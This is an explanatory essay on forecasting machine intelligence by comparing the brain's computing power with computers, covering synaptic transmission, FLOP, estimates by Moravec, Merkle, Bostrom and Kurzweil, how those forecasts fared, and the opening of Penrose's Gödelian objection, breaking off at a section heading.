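# Comparing brains with computers as a basis for forecasting machine intelligence

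## Neurons, operations and what a forecast assumes

Comparing the human brain with the computer is one of the oldest ways to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), dating back to 1950. A forecaster estimates how much computation the brain performs and how fast computers are improving, then works out when an affordable machine will perform as much. Some critics object that brain cells do not carry out the arithmetic operations that computer engineers count, so the comparison makes no sense. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects that human minds may depend on physical processes that no computer can reproduce.

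Both objections matter to anyone who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do and when. Weighing them requires some knowledge of how neurons signal, what a computer does in one operation, and how forecasters convert neural signaling into computer operations and then into a date.

### How a synapse passes on a signal

The brain contains somewhat under 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions (dendrites) that receive most of the incoming signals, and one long extension (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on its two sides, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond.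 This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its terminals. Each terminal meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where a narrow gap separates the two cells.

At the terminal, the spike opens another set of channels, which let calcium in. The terminal stores a signalling chemical, or transmitter, in small sacs called vesicles. Calcium binds to a sensor protein on the vesicle's surface, the protein changes shape, and the vesicle fuses with the cell membrane and empties into the gap between the neurons. *Synaptotagmin Ca2+ Sensors and Their Spatial Coupling to Presynaptic Cav Channels* describes this sequence in detail. The transmitter drifts across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. Excitatory synapses push the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, their transmitter is usually glutamate. *Synaptic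 transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes glutamate's two main receptors. AMPA receptors pass a fast current, and NMDA receptors pass a slower, longer one. These currents change the receiving neuron's voltage.

*Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) compiles recordings from connected pairs of neurons in mice, rats, macaques and humans. In these pairs, one neuron's spike shifts the other's voltage by a median of only about 0.5 millivolts. A few connections are strong enough to trigger a new spike on their own, but otherwise the receiving neuron spikes only when many inputs add up. Eichler and colleagues cite a model-based estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses on a single neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex.

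Transmitter release is probabilistic. At a typical synapse in the forebrain, only about 15% of arriving spikes cause a vesicle to fuse, according to Körber and Kuner (2016), in *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles*. The probability depends on how many vesicles are ready at the membrane, how close they are to the calcium channels and how much calcium enters, and it differs even between synapses on the same axon. Much of this evidence comes from animals and may not fully apply to humans. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives about six release sites for each active zone (the patch of membrane where vesicles fuse) in human cortex, compared with about 1.6 in rats.

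A synapse's effect depends on timing, over spans from milliseconds to years. *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling* reports that at human synapses onto fast-spiking cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, the voltage starts to change about 1.3 milliseconds after the spike, takes about 2 milliseconds to rise, and then decays with a time constant of about 18 milliseconds. Two inputs that arrive 5 milliseconds apart therefore add together, while two that arrive 100 milliseconds apart hardly do. Spikes in quick succession can also enlarge the response, because calcium builds up in the terminal, or shrink it, because vesicles run out. Over minutes to years, the strength of the synapse itself changes, and the order of spikes affects how. In rodent cortex, as Eichler and colleagues describe, a synapse typically strengthens when its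 spike arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron spikes, and weakens when the order is reversed.

Acetylcholine, serotonin and other substances that circulate in the brain raise or lower the odds of transmitter release, and their levels vary with the time of day and the animal's behaviour and age. Temperature and the calcium in the surrounding fluid also affect synaptic transmission. Among the human recordings that de Kock and Feldmeyer list, the smallest voltage change was 0.18 millivolts, in tissue bathed in fluid with 1.3 millimoles of calcium per litre, and the largest was 2.01 millivolts, at 3 millimoles per litre. The studies also differ in the cells they sampled and the kind of average they report, so calcium may not explain the whole difference.

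### What a processor does in one FLOP

Computers mostly store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point form, which combines significant digits with an exponent that places the point, as in 4.56 × 10². A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 123 and 4.56, stored as 1.23 × 10² and 4.56 × 10⁰. It rewrites the second number as 0.0456 × 10² so that the exponents match, adds the two to get 1.2756 × 10², and rounds the result to 1.28 × 10², or 128. Real processors use binary digits (bits) and carry out each operation through many simpler logical steps. The same two numbers always give the same result under the same rounding rule.

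Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. In the example, rounding turned 127.56 into 128, and a machine with more digits would have kept the decimals. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits. Half precision uses 16 bits, or about three digits, and some AI hardware goes down to 8 bits or fewer, where a number can take at most 256 values. Low-precision operations need less circuitry, so one chip can usually do more of them each second, and a quoted speed is incomplete unless it includes the precision.

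FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second, whereas FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives examples of both. In 2020 a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 ran at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by 14 zeros). ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it on example pictures took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. At full speed, the processor would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify a picture and a little over a day to do the training.

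A computer needs more than speed in FLOP/s. Its processor stands idle part of the time if memory cannot supply numbers fast enough. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and warns that a FLOP/s figure alone does not show which actual machines could do the brain's work.

### From a count to a date

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their versions differ in detail but share an argument with four premises:

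1. The brain does its tasks through events that neuroscientists can count, chiefly spikes arriving at synapses.
2. Each event corresponds to some number of FLOP, so the count converts into a figure in FLOP/s.
3. The FLOP/s that a given sum of money buys will keep growing at a rate steady enough to show when it reaches that figure.
4. Once the hardware exists, software that uses it to do the brain's tasks will follow without long delay.

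The conclusion is that machines will match the brain's performance at about the date that the third premise yields.

The projection is simple arithmetic. Suppose that $10,000 buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s today, that the brain's figure is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and that FLOP/s per dollar double every two years. Closing this hundredfold gap takes between six and seven doublings, so $10,000 would buy the brain's figure in about 13 years. If the brain's figure were ten times higher, the date would be about six and a half years later.

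"Software" in the fourth premise includes trained models as well as programs that people write by hand. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised, as Carlsmith notes, that hardware alone is not enough, and both gave further reasons to expect the software. Developers train a machine learning model by running it a great many times and adjusting it as they go. For such models, the fourth premise involves the training compute, which is a total in FLOP, as well as the FLOP/s needed to run the finished model.

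The simplest count for the first two premises multiplies three factors. Carlsmith starts a longer estimate from the ranges below.

| Factor | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Measured, from samples |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | Measured, indirectly |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 to 100 | Chosen by the modeller |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Part measured, part chosen |

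A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. Multiplying the first two rows gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, including the many in which the synapse releases no transmitter.

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain, which are too small to see without an electron microscope. The total can be estimated by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, this gives 8.6 × 10¹³ to 8.6 × 10¹⁴. (*On human nanoscale synaptome* halves a product of this kind, because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice.) The number of neurons is also uncertain, though much less so than the number of synapses per neuron. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the 86 billion figure to a study of four male brains and calculates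 that those data are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five female brains, gives 61 to 73 billion.

Average firing rates are hard to measure because electrodes tend to pick up the busy neurons. AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, estimates in *Neuron firing rates in humans* that around 90% of neurons are too quiet to detect easily. The group relies more on an estimate based on energy use. Each spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. The cortex has enough for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. It fills about 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy. If energy use rises in proportion to volume and firing rate, the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.29 spikes per second. AI Impacts settles on a range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and says it is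 not very confident in the method.

The third factor, unlike the others, cannot be measured. It depends on how much of the process the modeller chooses to represent. One FLOP is enough to treat the event as a single addition, in which the computer adds a number for the synapse's strength to a number for the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred FLOP can include more detail, such as the rise and decay of the current or the randomness of neurotransmitter release. Finer detail requires still more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* surveys published figures for the whole brain, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. The highest come from attempts to represent the brain's chemistry as well as its spikes. The simple count also leaves out the changes in synaptic strength that underlie learning, and signals that bypass chemical synapses, such as currents through electrical junctions between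 cells.

### What a FLOP/s figure for the brain can mean

The word "corresponds" in the second premise is open to three readings, and the same number can appear in each.

- The equivalence claim is that the brain's activity equals some number of FLOP/s. Example: "The human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s."
- The sufficiency claim is that some number of FLOP/s is enough, with the right software, to do the tasks the brain does. Example: "A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could do anything a human brain can do, if someone wrote the right program for it."
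- The necessity claim is that a machine needs at least some number of FLOP/s to do those tasks. Example: "No computer with less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s will ever do everything a human brain can do, however good its program."

Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river can count the bricks in one that already stands there. That many bricks are enough, though a cleverer builder might need fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, the builder can still ask how many bricks would carry the same traffic, but the question of how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith's own estimates are of how much computation would be enough, and they do not assume that anything in the brain resembles a FLOP.

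A forecast that machines will have enough computing power by 2040 needs a sufficiency claim, while a forecast that they cannot have enough before then needs a necessity claim. The equivalence claim describes the brain, so a forecaster must add another premise to draw a conclusion about machines.

A category error is the mistake of applying to something a property that only another kind of thing can have, such as asking how much Tuesday weighs. It differs from a measurement error, such as underestimating the weight of a suitcase, which a set of scales can correct. Critics who call a FLOP/s figure for the brain a category error mean that FLOP/s is the wrong kind of unit for a brain, so better measurement would not fix the figure.

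The forecasts are about capability, which is what a system can do, judged by its outputs for given inputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Testing the code shows whether the system can do the task, but not whether it experiences anything. An objection from consciousness therefore bears on the forecasts only if it also implies that there is some output a machine cannot produce. Penrose's objection does imply this, because he argues that human mathematicians can do what no computation can.

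## 1950 to 2005: dates drawn from estimates of the brain's computing power

The first forecast of this kind was based on the brain's storage capacity, with little attention to its speed. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and has to say which is which. He predicted that "in about fifty years' time" computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

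### Turing's and von Neumann's estimates

At the time, estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end. He thought the brain probably used most of this capacity to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher thinking, so he expected 10⁹ bits to be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. For scale, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 bits, so storage had to grow about 6,000-fold to meet his forecast.

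Turing's date rested almost entirely on software. He saw little need for faster machines, since the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write about 10⁹ digits, and he wanted something quicker. He suggested writing a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it.

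John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 design most computers still follow, made a longer comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, which appeared in 1958, a year after his death. To estimate the brain's memory, he assumed that a sensory neuron takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, each worth one bit. He then treated all of the brain's neurons, which he put at 10¹⁰, as if they were sensory:

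14 × 10¹⁰ bits per second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds (about 60 years) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

Von Neumann's calculation assumes that the brain never truly forgets anything, and its result is nearly 300,000 times the top of Turing's range. Neither man could check his figure, because nobody knew where or how the brain stored memories. Von Neumann compared his generation's ignorance with that of the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. His figure for bits per second measures the brain's input rather than its processing, so it cannot substitute for an estimate in FLOP/s.

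Von Neumann also compared neurons with vacuum tubes and transistors, which could switch 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. But neurons used 10⁸ to 10⁹ times less space and energy, so for the same volume or power, the brain could perform about 10⁴ times as many actions. He warned that many slow parts working at once cannot always replace one fast part working in sequence, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. He also warned that if a neuron's response depends on which combination of synapses receives a signal, synapses should be counted instead of neurons, which could raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

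He also doubted that the brain calculates as computers do. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts that he saw "a prima facie digital character" in the nervous system, because a neuron either sends a pulse or does not, but believed that neurons convey quantities by how often they fire. Expressing a number to one part in a hundred this way takes about a hundred pulses, so he concluded that the brain works to a precision of only two or three decimal digits. Computers of his day needed the ten or twelve digits they used, because long calculations magnify small errors. If each step enlarges an existing error by 5%, 425 steps enlarge it a billionfold.

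A brain with such low precision cannot be running long chains of arithmetic. It trades precision for reliability, because losing one pulse barely changes an average rate, while one wrong digit can ruin a written number. Von Neumann called this a statistical code and inferred that the brain's internal language differs from the mathematics people consciously use. He gave no date for machines to match the brain. His argument also casts doubt on converting a count of neural events into a count of arithmetic operations, since the two may not be steps of the same kind.

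### Dreyfus and the biological assumption

Other scientists compared the brain to a computer with fewer reservations. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch called the brain "a logical machine" made of some ten billion relays, each with two states, pulse or no pulse. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this view in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He used the term "biological assumption" for the idea that at some level, usually that of neurons, the brain processes information in discrete steps using something like on/off switches.

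Dreyfus accepted that a neuron either fires or does not, but he denied that this makes the brain a digital computer. He argued that a system is digital only if its individual pulses are the units that carry information. If the rate of firing carries the information instead, and rates vary continuously, then the brain works more like an analog device, which represents one quantity by another, as a thermometer represents temperature by the height of a column of liquid. He drew on von Neumann's account for support. He also thought that neurons interact far more than a computer's separate components do, and that the biological evidence therefore counted, if anything, against intelligence in digital machines.

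This removes one argument for AI, namely that brains are digital computers and brains are intelligent, so digital computers can be intelligent. A digital computer could still produce the same behaviour as a brain. Turing had already granted that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, and replied with the example of an analog calculator that gives a slightly different value of π each time it is asked. A digital computer can imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator will find it very hard to tell the two apart.

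Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Dreyfus's book among objections that "are not objections to AI", because intelligent machines need neither a classical computer architecture nor consciousness. That is a fair answer to his point about biology. It does not address his separate argument that much human skill cannot be written down as explicit rules, which does concern what machines can do. For forecasters, the biological point counts against the equivalence claim but not the sufficiency claim. It does not settle how many operations a computer would need to imitate continuously varying quantities.

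### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power without counting the brain's events. He took a part of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, measured the computing power they needed for it, and scaled up to the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it well and robots needed to do something similar.

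The human retina sends its output down about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and the retina handles about ten complete images per second. Moravec knew from his own work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina's work therefore takes:

10⁶ patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

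Moravec wrote this as 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The ratio is rough, since his own dimensions for the retina, under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, imply a value of at least 30,000. In a later version that the Foresight Institute quotes, he compared weights and got 75,000, which he again rounded up to reach 10¹⁴.

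In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his first estimate, written up in 1974, compared switching operations in the brain and in circuits and came to 10¹² per second. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he started with the retina and scaled by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given a ratio of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10¹² again. Scaling by volume rather than neuron count therefore raises the estimate a hundredfold, even if the figure for the retina is exactly right.

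Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so it would have to run about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match Deep Blue's special chips. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows little more than that the estimate is not absurd. If the fraction were a three-hundredth or a third, the same match would have supported a different figure for the brain.

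Moravec based his dates on the price of computing power. *Mind Children* predicted 10¹³ operations per second in a supercomputer by about 2010 and, as Moravec recalls it, in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. His 1998 paper predicted that 10¹⁴ operations per second would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that low price because he expected few people to spend millions imitating one human when humans were plentiful. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take between 17 and 18 doublings, ending around 2016 if computing power doubled every year and around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

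### Counting synapses instead

The other common method simply counts synaptic events. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used it in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) and got 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. He compared this with two other estimates of his own, one of which used a version of the retina calculation and gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

Merkle's third estimate began from the brain's energy supply. In many nerve fibres, a fatty sheath covers the axon except at gaps about a millimetre apart, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. With a capacitance of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, the energy per jump is ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If 10 watts are available for this, the brain can produce at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. Merkle then argued that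 a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, because people recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is time for at most 100 synapses in a row over a path of about 100 millimetres. One jump therefore corresponds to roughly one synapse operation. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second and did not say when computers would match it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his upper estimate on a synapse count and took his lower one, 10¹⁴, from Moravec. Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he relied mainly on simulations of individual brain regions, scaled up to the whole brain. These gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but he adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

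| Forecast | Inputs | Unit | Result per second | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina (10⁹) × 10,000 | Computer operations | 10¹³ | About 2010 (supercomputer); 2020 to 2030 ($10,000) |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina (10⁹) × 100,000 | Computer instructions | 10¹⁴ | 2020s ($1,000) |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 impulses per second | Synapse operations | 10¹⁶ | None |
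| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | Bits, treated as operations | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 (supercomputer) |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 per second | Calculations | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 (personal computer) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulated brain regions, scaled up, with a margin | Calculations | 10¹⁶ | About 2010 (supercomputer); about 2020 (personal computer) |

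### Why one method gives such different answers

The estimates based on synapse counts all multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, and most of the disagreement comes from the firing rate. Merkle assumed 10 signals per second, Bostrom 100 and Kurzweil 200. AI Impacts later estimated 0.1 to 2. At one signal per second, Merkle's estimate would fall to 10¹⁵, Bostrom's to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's to 10¹⁴. The number of synapses matters less, since all three assumed between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

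They also differed over how to count each signal. Merkle counted it as one operation. Bostrom counted it as five bits and called the product "ops", although a bit measures information and an operation is a step of work. In 2005, Kurzweil made a second estimate, for a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's brain. He allowed about a thousand calculations per signal, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, which revisits Merkle's calculation, acknowledges that its own figures involve many "apples-to-oranges" comparisons, because one processor operation may or may not correspond to one FLOP.

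The level of detail in a simulation can affect an estimate of the computing power required more than any other factor. In *Byte* magazine in April 1985, John Stevens calculated that a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a single retinal cell completely for a hundredth of a second. A Cray of that period performed around 10⁸ operations per second, so simulating one cell in real time would take roughly 10¹² per second. Moravec allowed 10⁹ for the whole retina. Stevens wanted to reproduce the cell's electrical behaviour, whereas Moravec wanted to reproduce only the retina's detection of edges and movement. Moravec's kind of figure is the one needed to forecast capability, provided that the program does everything useful that the tissue does.

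Because computing power grows steadily, these disagreements about the brain's computing power change the forecast date relatively little. Bostrom noted that raising his upper estimate tenfold would delay its date by only three to five years. The thousandfold gap between his lower and upper estimates amounted to 11 to 16 years. This tolerance for error is the method's main attraction, but it lasts only as long as computing power keeps doubling quickly. Bostrom doubted that anyone could rely on the trend for more than about fifteen years.

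### How the hardware forecasts came out

Computers had the amount of storage Turing asked for sooner than he expected. Moravec noted that by 1998 the largest supercomputers could have a trillion bytes of memory, or 8 × 10¹² bits, thousands of times that amount.

Moravec's first date depended on a project the size of the Apollo programme, which he thought could connect a million chips and reach 10¹² operations per second within about ten years of 1974. Nobody funded such a project. At the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of that power in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. This forecast was close, since Bostrom put the fastest machine of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10¹². *Mind Children* predicted 10¹³ by 2010. Several supercomputers had passed that by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six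 million dollars. The forecast for a $10,000 machine also held, since in 2020 that amount bought a processor running at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 has roughly come true as well. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and runs at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. US consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1998, so the card cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not including the computer needed to run it. The match is approximate because Moravec counted instructions and Nvidia counts FLOP.

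Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005. He expected them to reach his upper figure, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith. Kurzweil's forecasts were nearly right for supercomputers but far too high for personal computers. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011, about a year later than he had predicted. But the $10,000 processor of 2020 had only a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast for personal computers in his 2005 estimate, and a two-hundredth of his 1999 estimate, even though it cost more than most personal computers.

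### How the machines performed

No program had met Turing's standard by 2000, but one did about 25 years later. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported five-minute conversations in which interrogators spoke to a person and a program at the same time. The interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to adopt a human persona, for the person 73% of the time, compared with the 30% Turing had asked for. They took another model, Meta's Llama 3.1, for the person 56% of the time. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. That is more than 6,000 times Turing's 10⁹ and well inside his range for the whole brain. The first machines to manage the task therefore had far more storage than Turing asked for, though this does not prove that his figure was too low, because a smaller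 program might also succeed.

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power in 2005, but no machine of human ability followed. Bostrom wrote that month that there seemed to have been "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence". He had guessed in his original paper that by 2012 neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them, but no such program appeared. In 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, at under 50% by 2033. The date *Mind Children* gave for a supercomputer of human ability also passed without one, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later used that forecast as an example in his criticism of forecasts from biology.

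Moravec did not claim that machines would match human abilities as soon as the hardware was ready. He compared human skills to a landscape slowly flooded by rising computer power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century, or by the late 2040s, so that forecast is still open. Progress has been less orderly than he pictured. By the mid-2020s, programs conversed fluently, but robots still handled unfamiliar objects less skilfully than people. Kurzweil's best-known performance forecast, that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029, is not yet due.

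### The objection that hardware without software predicts nothing

These results bear out an old complaint that charts of hardware prices don't show when somebody will write the software. Thomas Donaldson put a version of this to Merkle in an online exchange in June 1989, which Merkle quotes in his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*. Donaldson wrote that a tenfold error in the estimate was "trivia" and wanted to know what the estimate signified. In an article that August, Merkle granted that software "remains a major challenge". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had gone further, holding that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

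Moravec replied that hardware had been holding the software back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but shrinking budgets kept AI researchers on machines of about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. Their programs improved once they had better machines. Robots could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read print using hand-coded rules appeared at around 10 MIPS, and ones that learned new typefaces from examples appeared at around 100 MIPS. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, which Carlsmith quotes, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

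The pattern is real, but it comes from a few tasks that Moravec picked, and it does not show that the next increase in power will bring the next skill. The later history of machine learning supports his reply better. Training the image classifier ResNet-152 took 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have required about 300,000 years on an AI researcher's computer in 1990, running at a million operations per second. No theoretical breakthrough could have produced that particular program on that hardware. McCarthy may still have been right that some cleverer program would have run on it, but nobody has found one that does what the large trained models do.

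Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the software and expected most of it to come from studying the brain. Scanners were improving quickly, and researchers had already modelled several regions. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be impossibly complicated, because the genome that specifies it holds only about 800 million bytes, many of them repetitive. Moravec had similarly argued that a few billion bits are too few to list the connections of 100 billion neurons, so most of the brain's structure must come from regular patterns that experience then shapes. Bostrom added that when experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features, and that people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. This evidence suggests that a fairly simple learning system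 could acquire many different skills, but it can't be used to estimate how long finding such a system will take.

Developers made the software that now holds conversations by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by copying brain scans. This method is closer to the education that Turing proposed and to Moravec's expectation that large computers would learn from data and pass on the finished program. Kurzweil was right that capable software would follow the hardware within a few decades, but mostly wrong about how people would make it.

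Training also changes the objection because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. A forecaster can therefore try to estimate part of the difficulty of producing the software. The brain estimates by Moravec, Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil cover only the computing power needed to run a finished mind.

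## From 1989: Penrose's argument that human understanding is not computation

The estimates from Moravec to Kurzweil all assume that a computer with enough FLOP/s and the right program could run a mind. Roger Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, at greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that human understanding cannot be a computation of any kind. If he is right, no number of FLOP/s would let a computer do everything people do, and more accurate synapse counts would not fix the estimates.

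### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The system is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction, and sound if they lead only to truths. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that in every consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic, some true arithmetical statement cannot be proved.

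Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. He could then write an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then G has no proof, because a proof would make G false. G is therefore true, since that is what it states. Adding G to the axioms still leaves a true sentence without a proof, because the larger system has its own Gödel sentence, as IAI's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* explains.

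By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system F of this kind cannot prove that F is consistent. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, his review of *Shadows* for the journal *Psyche*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains how the two theorems connect. Elementary arithmetic is enough to prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then F's Gödel sentence is true". Anyone who also knows that F is consistent can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. Most of the dispute about Penrose's argument is over whether people can know that F is consistent.

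Penrose mainly used a version that goes back to Turing, about computer programs that never halt. A program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt if it finds one, and otherwise will run forever. Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and write C_q(n) for program q running on input n. Now suppose that A is a method for recognising programs that run forever: given q and n, A halts only if C_q(n) never does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, another of the *Psyche* reviewers, goes through the reasoning, which McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, finds convincing as far as it goes:

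1. Give A the same number twice, as A(n, n). This is a program with one number as input, so it is already on the list, say as program k. C_k(n) and A(n, n) are then the same computation.
2. Let n be k itself. C_k(k) and A(k, k) are the same computation.
3. If A(k, k) halted, that would be A's signal that C_k(k) runs forever. One computation cannot both halt and run forever.
4. So if A is sound, C_k(k) runs forever, and A never signals it.

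A person who knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A cannot establish. Penrose confines his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts, which he calls "P-sentences". Hardly any mathematicians doubt that a given program either halts or does not, though they disagree about whether some very large infinite sets exist.

### From Lucas to Penrose

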